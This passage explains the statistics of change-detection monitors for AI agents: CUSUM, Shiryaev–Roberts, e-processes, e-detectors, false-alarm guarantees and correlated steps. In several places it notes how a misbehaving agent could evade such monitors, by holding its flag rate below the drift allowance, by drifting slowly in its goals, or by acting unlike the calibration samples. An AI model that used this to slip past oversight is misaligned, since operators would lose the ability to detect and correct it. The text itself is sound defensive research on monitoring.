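The Bayesian version also assumes a probability for the change itself. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) presents Albert Shiryaev's form, in which a benign agent has a fixed probability ρ of turning bad at each step. The detector tracks the probability *p* that the change has already happened. At each step it first raises *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)ρ, to allow for a change at this step, and then updates it by Bayes' rule using the new score. It raises an alarm when *p* reaches 1 − α. Under the assumed prior, the probability that the alarm comes before the change is then at most α. Shiryaev proved that if the threshold makes this probability exactly α, no rule that keeps it at or below α has a shorter average delay.

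With ρ = 0.001 and the example monitor, a long quiet stretch leaves *p* at about 1.1%. Successive flags raise it to 6%, 24%, 61%, 89%, 97.5% and 99.5%, so with α = 0.01 the alarm comes on the sixth flag in a row. This output is easier to explain to a reviewer than a CUSUM total of 9.21, but it is only as good as ρ. A value of 0.001 implies that 18% of all 200-step trajectories turn bad. If the true figure is one in a thousand, ρ should be about 0.000005, and the same confidence takes nine flags in a row. (Shiryaev–Roberts is what remains, after rescaling, as ρ shrinks to zero.)

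Some error in ρ is tolerable. In an example in *Change Detection Algorithms* where the true value was 0.05, a setting of 0.001 still worked acceptably, while 0.9 did not. For very small α, the delay is about

|log α| / (KL + |log(1 − ρ)|).

The second term in the denominator is how much the prior pushes towards an alarm at each step. The formula tends to underestimate the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated bell-curve scores whose average rose by one standard deviation, with ρ = 0.01. At a false alarm probability of 0.56%, the formula gives a delay of about 10 steps, but the simulated average was 13.9.

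### The drift allowance and its blind spot

Computing any of these statistics requires the probability of each score before and after the change. Sometimes both are easy to estimate. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied CUSUM to a harmless change that happens in most runs, the point at which a reasoning model stops exploring and settles on an answer. They used 100 past trajectories to estimate the distributions of the model's uncertainty before and after this point, then stopped the model once CUSUM detected the shift. Across three models and three benchmarks, the models averaged 63.1% accuracy, compared with 64.3% without early stopping, and wrote about 10% fewer tokens.

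Operators of agents usually have plenty of benign runs and few examples of serious misbehaviour. They can still standardise the suspicion score, so that benign steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and accumulate that:

W (new) = max(0, W (old) + z − k).

Here z is the standardised score and k is the drift allowance, a fixed amount subtracted at every step. While the agent is benign, a standardised score averages zero, so the total tends to fall only because k is subtracted. A true log-likelihood ratio needs no allowance because its average is already negative while the agent is benign.

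If benign scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 9.21, the average run length before a false alarm is about 64,000 steps with an allowance of 0.5, but only about 108 with no allowance. Removing the allowance does shorten the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation, from about 19 steps to 10.

For normally distributed scores, the log-likelihood ratio for a rise of δ is δ(z − δ/2). Setting the allowance k to half the expected rise therefore reproduces the true CUSUM, apart from a change of scale, but the operator must be able to say how large a rise to expect. *Change Detection Algorithms* lists three options: the smallest rise worth detecting, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. The detector is optimal only for the size the operator picks.

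CUSUM can take a long time to detect a sustained rise smaller than its allowance, k. If an agent's scores go up by 0.2 and stay there, the sum of 400 scores lies four standard deviations above its benign average, which is very strong evidence of a change. But with k = 0.5, the CUSUM total falls by 0.3 per step on average and keeps returning to zero. It takes about 2,800 steps, on average, before a chance run of high scores sets off the alarm. The example monitor has the same weakness when the flag rate is below its break-even level of about 5%, and an attacker who knows the settings can deliberately keep the rate below that level.

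Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried allowances of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on their prompts, and −0.5 detected attacks best on all six models they tested. A negative allowance also makes the total climb on ordinary text. That can work on prompts, which are short, with a threshold tuned on labelled examples. Over hundreds of steps, this climb alone would push a benign agent's total past any practical threshold.

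A safer way to cover small changes is to run several CUSUMs side by side, each built for a different flag rate. With four of them, raising every threshold from log γ to log 4γ keeps the average run length at γ or more, because the average of the four corresponding Shiryaev–Roberts statistics still rises by one per benign step. For the agent with a 10% flag rate, the detection delay rises from 109 steps to about 126. The agent with a 3% flag rate becomes detectable in principle, but detecting it would take nearly 5,000 steps.

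### A cheap monitor for the onset of failure

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a CUSUM monitor that needs no examples of failure and no second language model. After each step, the monitor records a numerical summary of the agent's output, how uncertain the agent was about its own words, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent used and whether the call returned an error. A small recurrent network, fitted only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's record, and the size of the prediction error is the suspicion score.

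Each of the three kinds of data has its own CUSUM with a drift allowance, and an alarm is raised when the highest of the three totals crosses a threshold. Dubey kept the totals separate because averaging would dilute a change that shows up in only one kind of data. Dubey set the threshold so that the highest total exceeded it in 5% of a set of healthy runs. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds. In simulated runs, keeping the totals separate contributed more to performance than the choice of network, and a different network with the same CUSUM setup did better than Dubey's.

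The study covered 2,823 runs on three agent frameworks, using three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In many of them Dubey introduced a fault partway through, so the moment of onset was known. Detection rates varied widely from one collection of runs to another:

| Fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors cascade | 17–100% |
| Agent's goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five collections |
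| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The last two faults change what the agent reads more than how it acts, so the prediction error barely moves.

Dubey also compared the CUSUM monitor with a detector that measures how far each step lies from healthy behaviour but keeps no running total. Over 1,002 runs with introduced faults, the CUSUM monitor led by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the onset, 14 points with four to eight steps, and 40 points with nine or more. One would expect this pattern from Lorden's law, since a detector that gathers evidence gradually needs enough steps to do so.

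Many trajectories end too soon after a failure begins for the monitor to catch it. Dubey tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, an outside collection, using 1,882 trajectories, of which 771 had failed. In 61% of the failures, the trajectory ended within three steps of the onset, and only 53 failures had nine or more steps left. The monitor caught about half of those 53 and 4.8% of all failures. No choice of threshold would have made the method work on tasks like these, though real misbehaviour by a persistent agent might well last longer.

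The monitor's definition of "healthy" was also narrow. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and moved it to another with the same tasks and tools, it barely beat chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones (an AUROC of 0.527, where 0.5 is chance) and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885. Failures that arose without an introduced fault were even harder to detect. Among 30 runs at a more random sampling setting, the monitor caught one of three fabricated results, and its false alarm rate on healthy runs was 36% even after recalibration to that setting. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that rates measured on introduced faults may not hold for natural ones.

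No monitor of this type detected slow goal drift. If the agent's aim shifts a little at each step, each step is still predictable from the one before, so the prediction error stays low and the allowance can cancel out what remains. Simple programmed checks did better on failures that could be defined in code. Recomputing the agent's stated total from its tool results caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Such checks only work on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

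### Averages that decay in clock time

CUSUM lowers its suspicion score when the evidence turns benign. Many monitors instead use a score that rises with each bad event and decays at a fixed rate, for example with a half-life of a few minutes. If a sensor reports every second, decay per reading and decay per second are equivalent. They differ for agents, which act at irregular speeds, and Modgil (2026) measured the consequences in *Bistable by Construction*.

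In earlier work, Modgil had found that a monitor of this kind was almost always in alarm on coding agents. An audit later showed that the software had been passing it a gap of zero seconds between actions, so the modelled "frustration" level it tracked had never faded. Modgil then tested the effect of the gap by replaying 20 recorded debugging trajectories of 25 to 59 actions with artificial gaps of 0 to 600 seconds. In the replays, the level faded towards a baseline of 0.10 with a half-life of 150 seconds, and the monitor fired at every action where the level was 0.7 or more. A trajectory counted as stuck in alarm if at least 90% of its actions after the first crossing stayed above that threshold.

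| Seconds between actions | Trajectories that reached the threshold | Trajectories stuck in alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 19 | 17 |
| 15 | 14 | 2 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

The agents behaved identically in every row. With a half-life of 150 seconds, the level loses 0.7% of its excess over the baseline in a gap of 1.5 seconds, which is too little to offset new events. In a gap of a minute it loses 24%, which is more than new events add. The monitor fires occasionally in a narrow band of speeds between these two, but no setting made it reliably pick out particular moments.

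The same cliff appeared without the elaborate model of frustration, in a simple running total that rose by 0.15 per error and decayed with the same half-life. A CUSUM over the same errors, with an allowance of 0.10 per action and a threshold of 1.0, fired at the same actions at every speed because its formula does not include time. This consistency did not make it accurate. The trajectories' error rates ranged from 9% to 64%, so nearly all of them exceeded the allowance, and two errors in quick succession were enough to trigger it. An operator would still have to set the allowance based on the error rates of ordinary runs.

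Modgil timed five debugging runs by a small, fast model, GPT-5.4-mini. The median gap between actions was 1.53 seconds and the longest was 15.9 seconds, both well within the range that keeps the monitor in permanent alarm. The first version of the paper presented this as typical of autonomous coding. A correction withdrew that claim because later work with larger models in a production system found slower agents and short sessions in which the level never built up. The same monitor could therefore be useless in two deployments, alarming constantly in one and never in the other, and an operator who doesn't log the time between actions can't tell which to expect.

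Triggering an alarm only when the level first crosses 0.7, and rearming it once the level falls below 0.5, reduced the repeated alarms to between zero and three per trajectory at every speed. The remaining alarms still did not coincide with the points where people would have stepped in. Modgil could check only one human-labelled trajectory, and in the earlier study three trained annotators had agreed on such points barely more often than chance.

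## What the error guarantees promise

The decaying score in Modgil's experiments had no proven error rate, so an operator could learn how often it raised false alarms only by running it. The SPRT and CUSUM do come with proofs, but the proofs bound different quantities. A claim that a monitor "controls false alarms" could refer to any row of this table:

| Guarantee | What it bounds | What is random | What it leaves out |
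|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's two error rates | The chance of a false alarm, and the chance of clearing a bad agent | The scores on one trajectory | Agents that fit neither assumed distribution or turn bad partway |
| Bound on ever raising a false alarm | The chance that a benign trajectory raises an alarm at any step | The scores on one trajectory | Missed detections |
| Bound on average run length | The expected number of steps before a false alarm | The scores on an endless benign trajectory | When the false alarms come; missed detections |
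| High-confidence bound from a calibration set | The false alarm rate of the threshold the operator chose | The calibration set, then the scores on a new trajectory | Unlucky calibration sets; unfamiliar tasks; missed detections |

All four guarantees depend on an accurate description of benign behaviour. They also apply to one trajectory (or one endless run) at a time. An operator who runs 1,000 benign trajectories a day, each with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, may still face ten false alarms a day.

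The calibration row differs from the others because the threshold is random. Suppose an operator collects 99 benign trajectories and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. Averaged over all possible calibration sets, 1% of new benign trajectories exceed the threshold. But the operator uses a single set for every later trajectory, and the false alarm rate is above 1% for 37% of possible sets and above 3% for 5% of them. The operator cannot tell from the calibration data whether the rate is too high. A high-confidence guarantee limits this risk by ensuring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the false alarm rate is at most α.

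### Betting against the benign hypothesis

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the modern form of these guarantees through a gambling game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the agent is not benign. Before each step, she spends all her money on tickets whose payoff depends on the next score. The tickets must be priced so that, if the agent is benign, each unit spent pays back at most one unit on average. Payoffs are never negative, so she can lose everything she has but no more.

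For the monitor that flags 2% of benign steps and 10% of bad ones, one such ticket pays 5 if the monitor flags the step and 0.918 if it does not. Under the benign hypothesis, the average payoff is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, so a price of 1 is fair. These payoffs are the likelihood ratios from the SPRT. The gambler's wealth is the product of the payoffs received so far, and its logarithm is the SPRT's running total.

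Every fair ticket implies a guess about how often a misbehaving agent is flagged. A ticket that pays 15 for a flag and 0.714 otherwise is also fair, and its payouts are the likelihood ratios for an agent with a 30% flag rate. The gambler can change tickets as she goes, provided she chooses each one before seeing the score that determines its payout.

If all the bets are fair, her wealth is a test martingale, a process that starts at one, never becomes negative, and has an expected next value, given everything so far, equal to its present value. The steps need not be independent, but each bet must be fair given the earlier steps. If some bets are worse than fair, her wealth is a test supermartingale.

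To gather evidence quickly, the gambler should maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth, not her expected wealth. On an agent with a 10% flag rate, a ticket that pays 50 for a flag and nothing otherwise returns 5 units on average, compared with 1.33 for the likelihood-ratio ticket. But it bankrupts her at the first step without a flag, which is step one 90% of the time, and she then has nothing left to bet, however many flags follow. The likelihood-ratio ticket gives the highest expected logarithm, which grows by the KL divergence, 0.084 per step.

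Operators rarely know a single benign distribution. Suppose the monitor flags 2% of benign steps on coding tasks and 4% on web tasks, and the operator can't always tell which kind of task an agent is doing. The gambler can play two games on the same scores, one with prices that are fair at 2% and the other at 4%, and report the smaller fortune. If ten steps contain two flags, she has 12.6 units in the 2% game and 3.7 in the 4% game, so she reports 3.7. If they contain no flags, she has 0.43 and 0.52, so she reports 0.43.

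Her reported figure is an e-process. Whichever benign rate is true, the figure never exceeds her wealth in the game that is fair at that rate, so its expected value is at most one whenever she stops. In general, an e-process is a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one under every benign distribution the operator allows and every stopping rule. Ramdas and colleagues point out that some benign hypotheses are so broad that no single game can make money against them, yet useful e-processes still exist because the gambler can play many games at once.

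### Ville's inequality

The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against a true hypothesis has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The proof is short. Choose any number of steps *n*, and let the gambler stop when her wealth first reaches 1/α, or at step *n* if it has not. No bet was better than fair, so her expected wealth when she stops is at most 1. Her wealth is at least 1/α if she reached the target and at least zero if she did not. Therefore

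1 ≥ expected wealth ≥ (1/α) × P(target reached by step *n*),

and the probability of reaching the target by step *n* is at most α. The bound is the same for every *n*, so it also holds for an unlimited number of steps. The proof works for any e-process, since it uses only the expected value at a stopping time.

For α = 0.01, the evidence must reach 100 to raise an alarm. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.61, the SPRT's one-sided boundary. The operator can check the evidence after every step because the 1% limit on the probability of a false alarm covers all the steps together. An alarm remains valid even if the evidence later falls below 100.

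An ordinary test loses its error guarantee when it is repeated as data arrive. If an investigator runs a two-sided 5% test after each of 100 normally distributed observations, it rejects a true hypothesis at some point about 37% of the time. The practice is common. In a survey cited by Ramdas and colleagues, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. An e-process keeps its guarantee even if the operator looks at the evidence, pauses for lack of budget and then resumes, without having planned to.

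Any valid sequential test can be expressed using an e-process. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) recalls a simple construction that shows this. It starts with any rule whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, and defines a process that is zero before the alarm and 1/α from then on. The process's expected value at any stopping time is at most one, so it is an e-process, and it reaches 1/α exactly when the rule raises its alarm. Because the construction starts with an existing rule, it doesn't help an operator build a good one.

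### Dividing the stake among starting points

A gambler who starts betting at step 1 loses most of her money over a long benign stretch, just as the SPRT's total falls. She can protect herself by holding some money back. On a task of at most 200 steps, she could divide her unit into 200 equal parts and start betting one more part at each step. Her total wealth, including money she has not yet bet, is still a test martingale, so raising an alarm when it reaches 100 still gives a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

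Suppose a better monitor flags 2% of benign steps and 30% of bad ones. If the agent turns bad after 100 benign steps, a gambler who bet everything from the start needs about 56 bad steps to reach 100. If the gambler instead splits the stake across different start times, the part first bet at the change has to grow 20,000-fold, which takes about 17 steps. Splitting the stake is slower when the agent is bad from the first step, because the undivided stake then needs only about 8 steps.

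If the task has no maximum length, the parts must shrink so that they still add up to one unit, for example 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. By the same calculation, a change at step 100 takes about 24 steps to detect, and a change at step 10,000 takes about 40. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) note in *E-detectors* that later changes take longer to detect because the test bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the worst-case delay has no limit.

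### E-detectors

The delay stops growing if the gambler receives a fresh unit at every step instead of dividing one unit among them. Each new unit starts its own e-process, and the detector adds up their values. Shin and colleagues call the result an e-detector. Formally, it is a non-negative process M, starting at zero, such that

expected value of M when one stops ≤ expected number of steps taken

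for every benign distribution and every stopping rule. An e-process has a budget of one unit for the whole trajectory, while an e-detector has a budget of one unit per step.

If the detector raises an alarm when M reaches γ, the average run length is at least γ, by the same argument as for Shiryaev–Roberts.

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector whose bets are likelihood ratios. CUSUM, before taking logarithms, tracks only the largest of the same fortunes, so it satisfies the inequality too. A gambler who saves her allowance and never bets has exactly *n* units after *n* steps. With a threshold of 10,000, this detector raises its alarm at step 10,000 whatever the agent does, so it meets the run-length target exactly without detecting anything.

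The bets need no model of how the scores are distributed. Suppose suspicion scores lie between 0 and 1, and the operator is confident that the expected score of a benign step, given all that came before, is at most 0.1. A ticket that pays 0.8 + 2*x* when the score is *x* then has an expected payoff of at most one, whatever the shape of the distribution. The detector is

M (new) = (1 + M (old)) × (0.8 + 2*x*).

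A step with a score of 0 multiplies the evidence by 0.8, and a step with a score of 0.6 doubles it. If the agent turns bad and half its steps score 0.6 while the rest score 0, the evidence takes about 39 steps to grow 10,000-fold. The bet size here is 2, and any value from 0 to 10 keeps the guarantee, but a poor choice slows detection. The guarantee fails if a benign task has steps with an expected score of 0.15.

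Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using the final point difference in each game. Their null hypothesis was that the team lost by at least one point on average, and their only other assumption was that no difference would exceed 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team in 2014.

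The bound on false alarms also requires no assumption about the change. Shin and colleagues allow for an adversary who watches the data and chooses when the change happens. Their bounds on detection delay require more assumptions, including some about how the scores behave after the change.

### What an average run length leaves open

An average run length of 10,000 steps does not by itself guarantee a particular false alarm rate for a 200-step trajectory. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate of one in 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰, or 1.98%, but the average alone does not ensure that the rate is constant.

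Ramdas gives a small counterexample. A detector tosses a coin and raises its alarm at step 1 if the coin lands heads and at step 7 if it lands tails. Its average run length is 4, but half of its false alarms come at the first step. The same construction works at any scale. A detector that raises its alarm at step 1 half the time and at step 19,999 otherwise has an average run length of 10,000, but its false alarm rate on 200-step trajectories is 50%.

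Differences between tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose one benign task in ten is unusual and triggers a false alarm every 50 steps on average, while the others go about 11,100 steps between false alarms. The average run length over all tasks is still about 10,000 steps. But if each trajectory lasts 200 steps, nearly every unusual task triggers a false alarm, and more than 11% of all benign trajectories have at least one.

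Average run length became the standard constraint through work such as Lorden's, which measured the risk of false alarms by this average alone, according to *Beyond boundaries*. Yajun Mei challenged the practice in 2008. Ramdas summarises the concern as a large average run length hiding a high risk of early false alarms. Mei's argument concerned benign behaviour that is a mixture of several distributions, where a detector with finite detection delays can have an infinite average run length. For example, if one benign task in a hundred never triggers the monitor, the average is infinite even if the other 99 all trigger false alarms within 50 steps.

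Other statisticians published responses in the same journal. One of these, *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), supports Mei's position and argues that detection is a local problem that needs local limits on false alarms.

Alexander Tartakovsky defended the criterion with an argument about the shape of the run-length distribution, which *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the First Exit Time of the Shiryaev-Roberts Diffusion* (2017) summarises. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that for a class of detectors including CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, the time to a false alarm approaches an exponential distribution as the threshold rises. An exponential distribution has only one parameter, its mean, so an operator who knows that the average is 10,000 steps can calculate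 the 2% figure for 200 steps and the figure for any other length.

Both arguments are correct under their own assumptions. Tartakovsky's argument applies to a detector whose benign scores follow one stable pattern, like readings from a single machine. Benign agent trajectories come from many kinds of task, which is much closer to Mei's mixtures. An operator can partly answer the objection by requiring an average run length of 10,000 on each kind of benign task separately, as the definition of an e-detector does, but must still know which kinds of task exist.

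Tartakovsky has also worked on the local limits that Mei's supporters wanted. *Asymptotically optimal pointwise and minimax change-point detection for general stochastic models* (Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky, 2018) bounds the probability of a false alarm within a window of fixed length, given that none has occurred before the window starts. An operator could use this to cap the probability of a false alarm at, for example, 2% in any stretch of 200 steps.

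### A bound for trajectories that end

E-detectors offer more than their average run length suggests. Ramdas proves that if an e-detector raises its alarm at γ, the probability of a false alarm by the end of a benign task is at most

(expected length of the task) / γ.

The proof is the same as for Ville's inequality, but with a larger bound on the expected evidence. Suppose the test stops at the alarm or at the end of the task, whichever comes first. The expected evidence at that point is at most the expected number of steps, and the evidence is at least γ if there was an alarm.

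A threshold of 10,000 therefore guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 2% on 200-step trajectories. Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky had already used this bound for Shiryaev–Roberts detectors and a fixed number of steps. Ramdas extended it to all e-detectors and to tasks whose length depends on what happens during them. If tasks average 80 steps, the rate is at most 0.8%, even if some run for 1,000 steps.

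This flexibility matters when an operator watches suspicious trajectories for longer. In another example from Ramdas, a coin toss at the first step determines whether a detector will raise its alarm at a random point in the first five steps or wait until step 20. For every fixed number of steps *t*, the false alarm probability is at most *t*/10. But an observer who sees the coin can watch for five steps if the alarm will come early and for one step otherwise. This observer watches for three steps on average and sees a false alarm 50% of the time. An e-detector with a threshold of 10 would keep that probability to at most 30%.

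The bound can also include only the steps the monitor scores. If an expensive monitor checks 40 of an agent's 200 actions, and the agent's earlier behaviour determines which ones, a threshold of 10,000 limits the false alarm rate to 0.4%.

Lowering the threshold to get the desired average run length weakens the guarantee. For the 2% and 10% monitor, a CUSUM threshold of 9.21 guarantees at most a 2% chance of a false alarm within 200 steps, and the actual chance is below 0.1%. A threshold of about 5.7 reduces the average run length to 10,000 steps and raises the actual chance to about 2%. But 5.7 is the logarithm of about 300, so the guaranteed limit rises to 200/300, or 67%. The actual chance of 2% at this threshold depends on the steps being independent and the benign flag rate being exactly 2%.

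Ramdas also proves the converse. Any alarm rule that satisfies the bound for every way of choosing when to stop watching is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold. Rules that control only the average run length form a larger class, and the additional rules can be useful. Suppose benign scores follow a standard normal distribution and a detector raises an alarm if the first score is above 1.28 or any later score is above 2.36. Its average run length is 100. If bad behaviour raises scores by one standard deviation, this detector catches an agent that is bad from the start on its first step 39% of the time, while no e-detector with a threshold of 100 can do so more than 9.2% of the time. But 10% of benign trajectories trigger a false alarm at step 1, and the worst-case average delay is 11.5 steps, compared with 10.8 for a detector that uses a single threshold at every step.

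### Which changes are detectable at all

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an exact condition for when detection is possible. It assumes that steps are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it, but allows many possible benign and bad distributions. The condition concerns yes-or-no questions about a fixed number of consecutive steps, such as "Did the monitor flag at least two of these five steps?" A detector for all the bad behaviours exists if and only if there is a numbered list of such questions, possibly endless, such that each bad behaviour makes "yes" more likely on at least one question than any benign behaviour does.

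Observing one step is sometimes not enough to detect a bad agent. Suppose benign agents have a flag rate of either 1% or 10%, depending on the task, and bad agents have a rate of 3%. A flag is most probable at the 10% rate and a quiet step at the 1% rate, so neither outcome of a single step points to a bad agent. But the probability of two to five flags in 100 steps is about 72% for a bad agent, compared with 26% for a benign agent at the 1% rate and 6% for one at the 10% rate, so the change is detectable over many steps. It would not be detectable if the benign rate could be anything from 1% to 10%, because some benign agents could then have the same 3% rate as the bad ones.

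To prove one direction, one can start a separate betting game for each question on the list and divide the initial unit among the games. Under any bad behaviour, at least one game's winnings grow without limit. In the other direction, a test that eventually detects every bad behaviour gives such a list: "Has the alarm come by step 1?", "By step 2?" and so on. The probability that the answer is yes never exceeds α under benign behaviour, but rises towards one under bad behaviour.

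For change detection, the same condition determines whether a detector can keep its worst-case delay proportional to log γ while limiting false alarms to *n*/γ by step *n*. The condition is not necessary if the only requirement is a large average run length. Ramdas constructs a case in which the best possible growth rate of evidence is zero, yet a detector has an average run length between γ and γ + 2 and a worst-case average delay of at most two steps. A detector can therefore meet the run-length target and respond quickly without the steady growth of evidence that the other guarantees require, which is another reason to distrust average run length on its own.

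The condition also ensures only that the average delay is finite for each bad behaviour separately, and there may be no single limit that covers all of them. A behaviour that barely differs from a benign one can take far longer to detect than any real task lasts.

### Missed detections

A test can have a valid false alarm guarantee and still never detect anything, as with the test martingale of a gambler who never bets. Polson and colleagues distinguish validity from efficiency, noting that the false alarm bound holds for any e-process but that fast detection requires evidence built on a suitable model of the bad behaviour.

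Wald's β is the only entry in the table that limits missed detections, and it covers only the bad distribution specified in advance. A gambler betting on a 10% flag rate typically has about 0.001 units left after 200 steps against the cautious attacker, whose flag rate is 3%.

A test has "power one" if it eventually detects every listed alternative with probability one. This property offers little help either, because detection can take a long time. The earlier mixture over four flag rates has power one against the 3% attacker but needs about two thousand steps to detect it.

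An operator can try to estimate the miss rate from past bad trajectories, just as they would estimate the false alarm rate from benign ones. This uses a sample in place of a mathematical model of bad behaviour, so the estimate holds only if future misbehaviour resembles the sample. Accidental failures by the same agent on the same tasks may well resemble it, but an attacker who has studied the monitor can choose behaviour that the sample does not contain.

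## When steps depend on one another

The error rates calculated so far for the monitor that flags 2% of good steps and 10% of bad ones are correct only if each flag is independent of the others. The steps of a real agent affect one another in several ways.

Some hard or unusual tasks raise the suspicion score of every step. An early error can also lead to later ones. An agent that misreads a file at step 10 may spend the next thirty steps acting on the misreading. Many monitors, including the verifiers that Schirmer and colleagues tested, reread the transcript as it grows, so one odd command at step 12 can raise the scores of later steps. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats work with a language model as a dependent process, in which conversation over several turns, document retrieval and tool use all make each observation depend on earlier ones.

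The operator's interventions add to the dependence, because an agent behaves differently just after a refusal. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in forecasting models that keep adjusting to new data. Their monitor reset part of the adjustment whenever it raised an alarm. On a stream of weather data, the monitor's response to a three-step disturbance made the errors of two of the three models grow out of control. The third model ended with at least seven times the error it had without the monitor.

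### One odd event counted ten times

Suppose the monitor reads the latest ten steps each time and raises a flag if any of them looks odd. A single odd command then produces ten flags in a row. If odd commands are five times as common under bad behaviour as under benign behaviour, this command should raise the likelihood ratio of bad to benign behaviour by a factor of 5. A running total that treats the ten flags as independent multiplies the ratio by 5 for each flag, which raises it by a factor of about 9.8 million.

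This dependence causes many more false alarms. If 0.2% of benign steps contain an odd command, the monitor flags about 2% of benign steps, as the operator assumed, so checking only the overall flag rate would not reveal the problem. But a CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 raises an alarm at the sixth flag in a row, so nearly every odd command sets it off. About 32% of benign 200-step trajectories trigger a false alarm, although the guarantee for independent steps was at most 2%.

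### How correlation widens the total

For numerical scores, the correlation ρ between neighbouring steps can describe the dependence. In the simplest model, autoregressive noise, each score keeps a fraction ρ of the previous score's deviation from the average and adds independent noise. Scores *h* steps apart then have correlation ρʰ.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Independent pairs contribute nothing, but positively correlated pairs all push the variance up. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, show that over a long stretch the variance grows by a factor of about

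1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

The factor is 3 when ρ is 0.5 and 9 when ρ is 0.8. At 0.8, the average of 200 scores is about as reliable as the average of 22 independent ones.

Short trajectories suffer somewhat less, because each step has fewer neighbours. In the earlier bell-curve example, benign scores averaged 0, bad scores averaged 1, and the test checked the sum of ten scores once. Over ten steps the variance grows 2.6-fold at ρ = 0.5 and 5.4-fold at ρ = 0.8:

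| Correlation between neighbouring steps | False alarm rate with the original threshold | Power after raising the threshold to restore 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 39% |

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated the same problem for a test that searches a complete series for a change in its average. They set the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on independent data and applied it to autoregressive noise that contained no change. The false alarm rate rose substantially as ρ increased. Multiplying the threshold for the test statistic by the square root of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) brought the rate back to 5% or below, but made the test slightly too cautious when ρ was close to 1.

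They also measured how much power the corrected test loses compared with a test that models the correlation properly. Each simulated series had 80 observations and jumped by two standard deviations after the 20th. With both tests tuned to a 1% false alarm rate, the corrected test found the jump almost as often as the other until ρ reached about 0.7, but lost a lot of power above that. At ρ = 0.95, neighbouring noise values typically differ by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so a sudden jump of 2 stands out when a test compares each score with the one before, but not when it only averages long stretches.

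The correction also requires a good estimate of the correlation, which is hard to get from a single run. Han and colleagues set CUSUM thresholds by resampling the first 6,000 scores of a run in blocks, a standard way to preserve dependence. They checked the method on independent data, which should have been an easy case. With blocks of 96 steps, 34% of runs raised an alarm, and with blocks of 500 steps, 62% did. An agent operator rarely has 6,000 steps from one trajectory, so they would have to pool many trajectories to estimate the correlation.

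### Conditioning on the history

A likelihood ratio accounts exactly for dependence if both of its probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. In the ten-flag example, the first flag still has a ratio of 5. Once the odd command is in the window, the next nine flags are certain under either hypothesis, so their ratios are 1 and they leave the total unchanged.

When each command is recorded only once, the evidence is also much weaker. If 1% of bad steps and 0.2% of benign steps contain a new odd command, the average gain is 0.008 per bad step, compared with 0.084 in the naive calculation. Reaching a CUSUM threshold of 9.21 would take about 1,130 steps rather than the 109 the operator expected.

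Lai built the general theory for this kind of test, and Tartakovsky and others extended it. The theory uses the average log-likelihood ratio gained per step over a long run of bad behaviour, written I. For independent steps, I is the KL divergence. If the average gain converges to I quickly enough, an SPRT with a small false alarm rate α detects a bad agent after about |log α|/I steps, and no other test with the same error limits needs fewer steps to first order. "Quickly enough" means that, for any chosen margin, the last time the average strays from I by more than that margin has a finite expected value.

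In 1998, Lai extended Lorden's result on change detection in the same way. A CUSUM built from conditional likelihood ratios has a worst-case delay of about log γ / I when the average run length must be at least γ, and again no rule improves on this to first order. The condition is stricter here, since evidence must accumulate at a rate close to I whenever the change occurs and whatever happened before it.

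Dependence can also mean that CUSUM needs to store more than a single number, because the probability of a step under bad behaviour may depend on when that behaviour began. Lai's version therefore recalculates the evidence for every starting point within the last *m* steps. A threshold of log(2*m*/α) keeps the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of *m* steps at or below α. For *m* = 200 and α = 2%, the threshold is 9.90.

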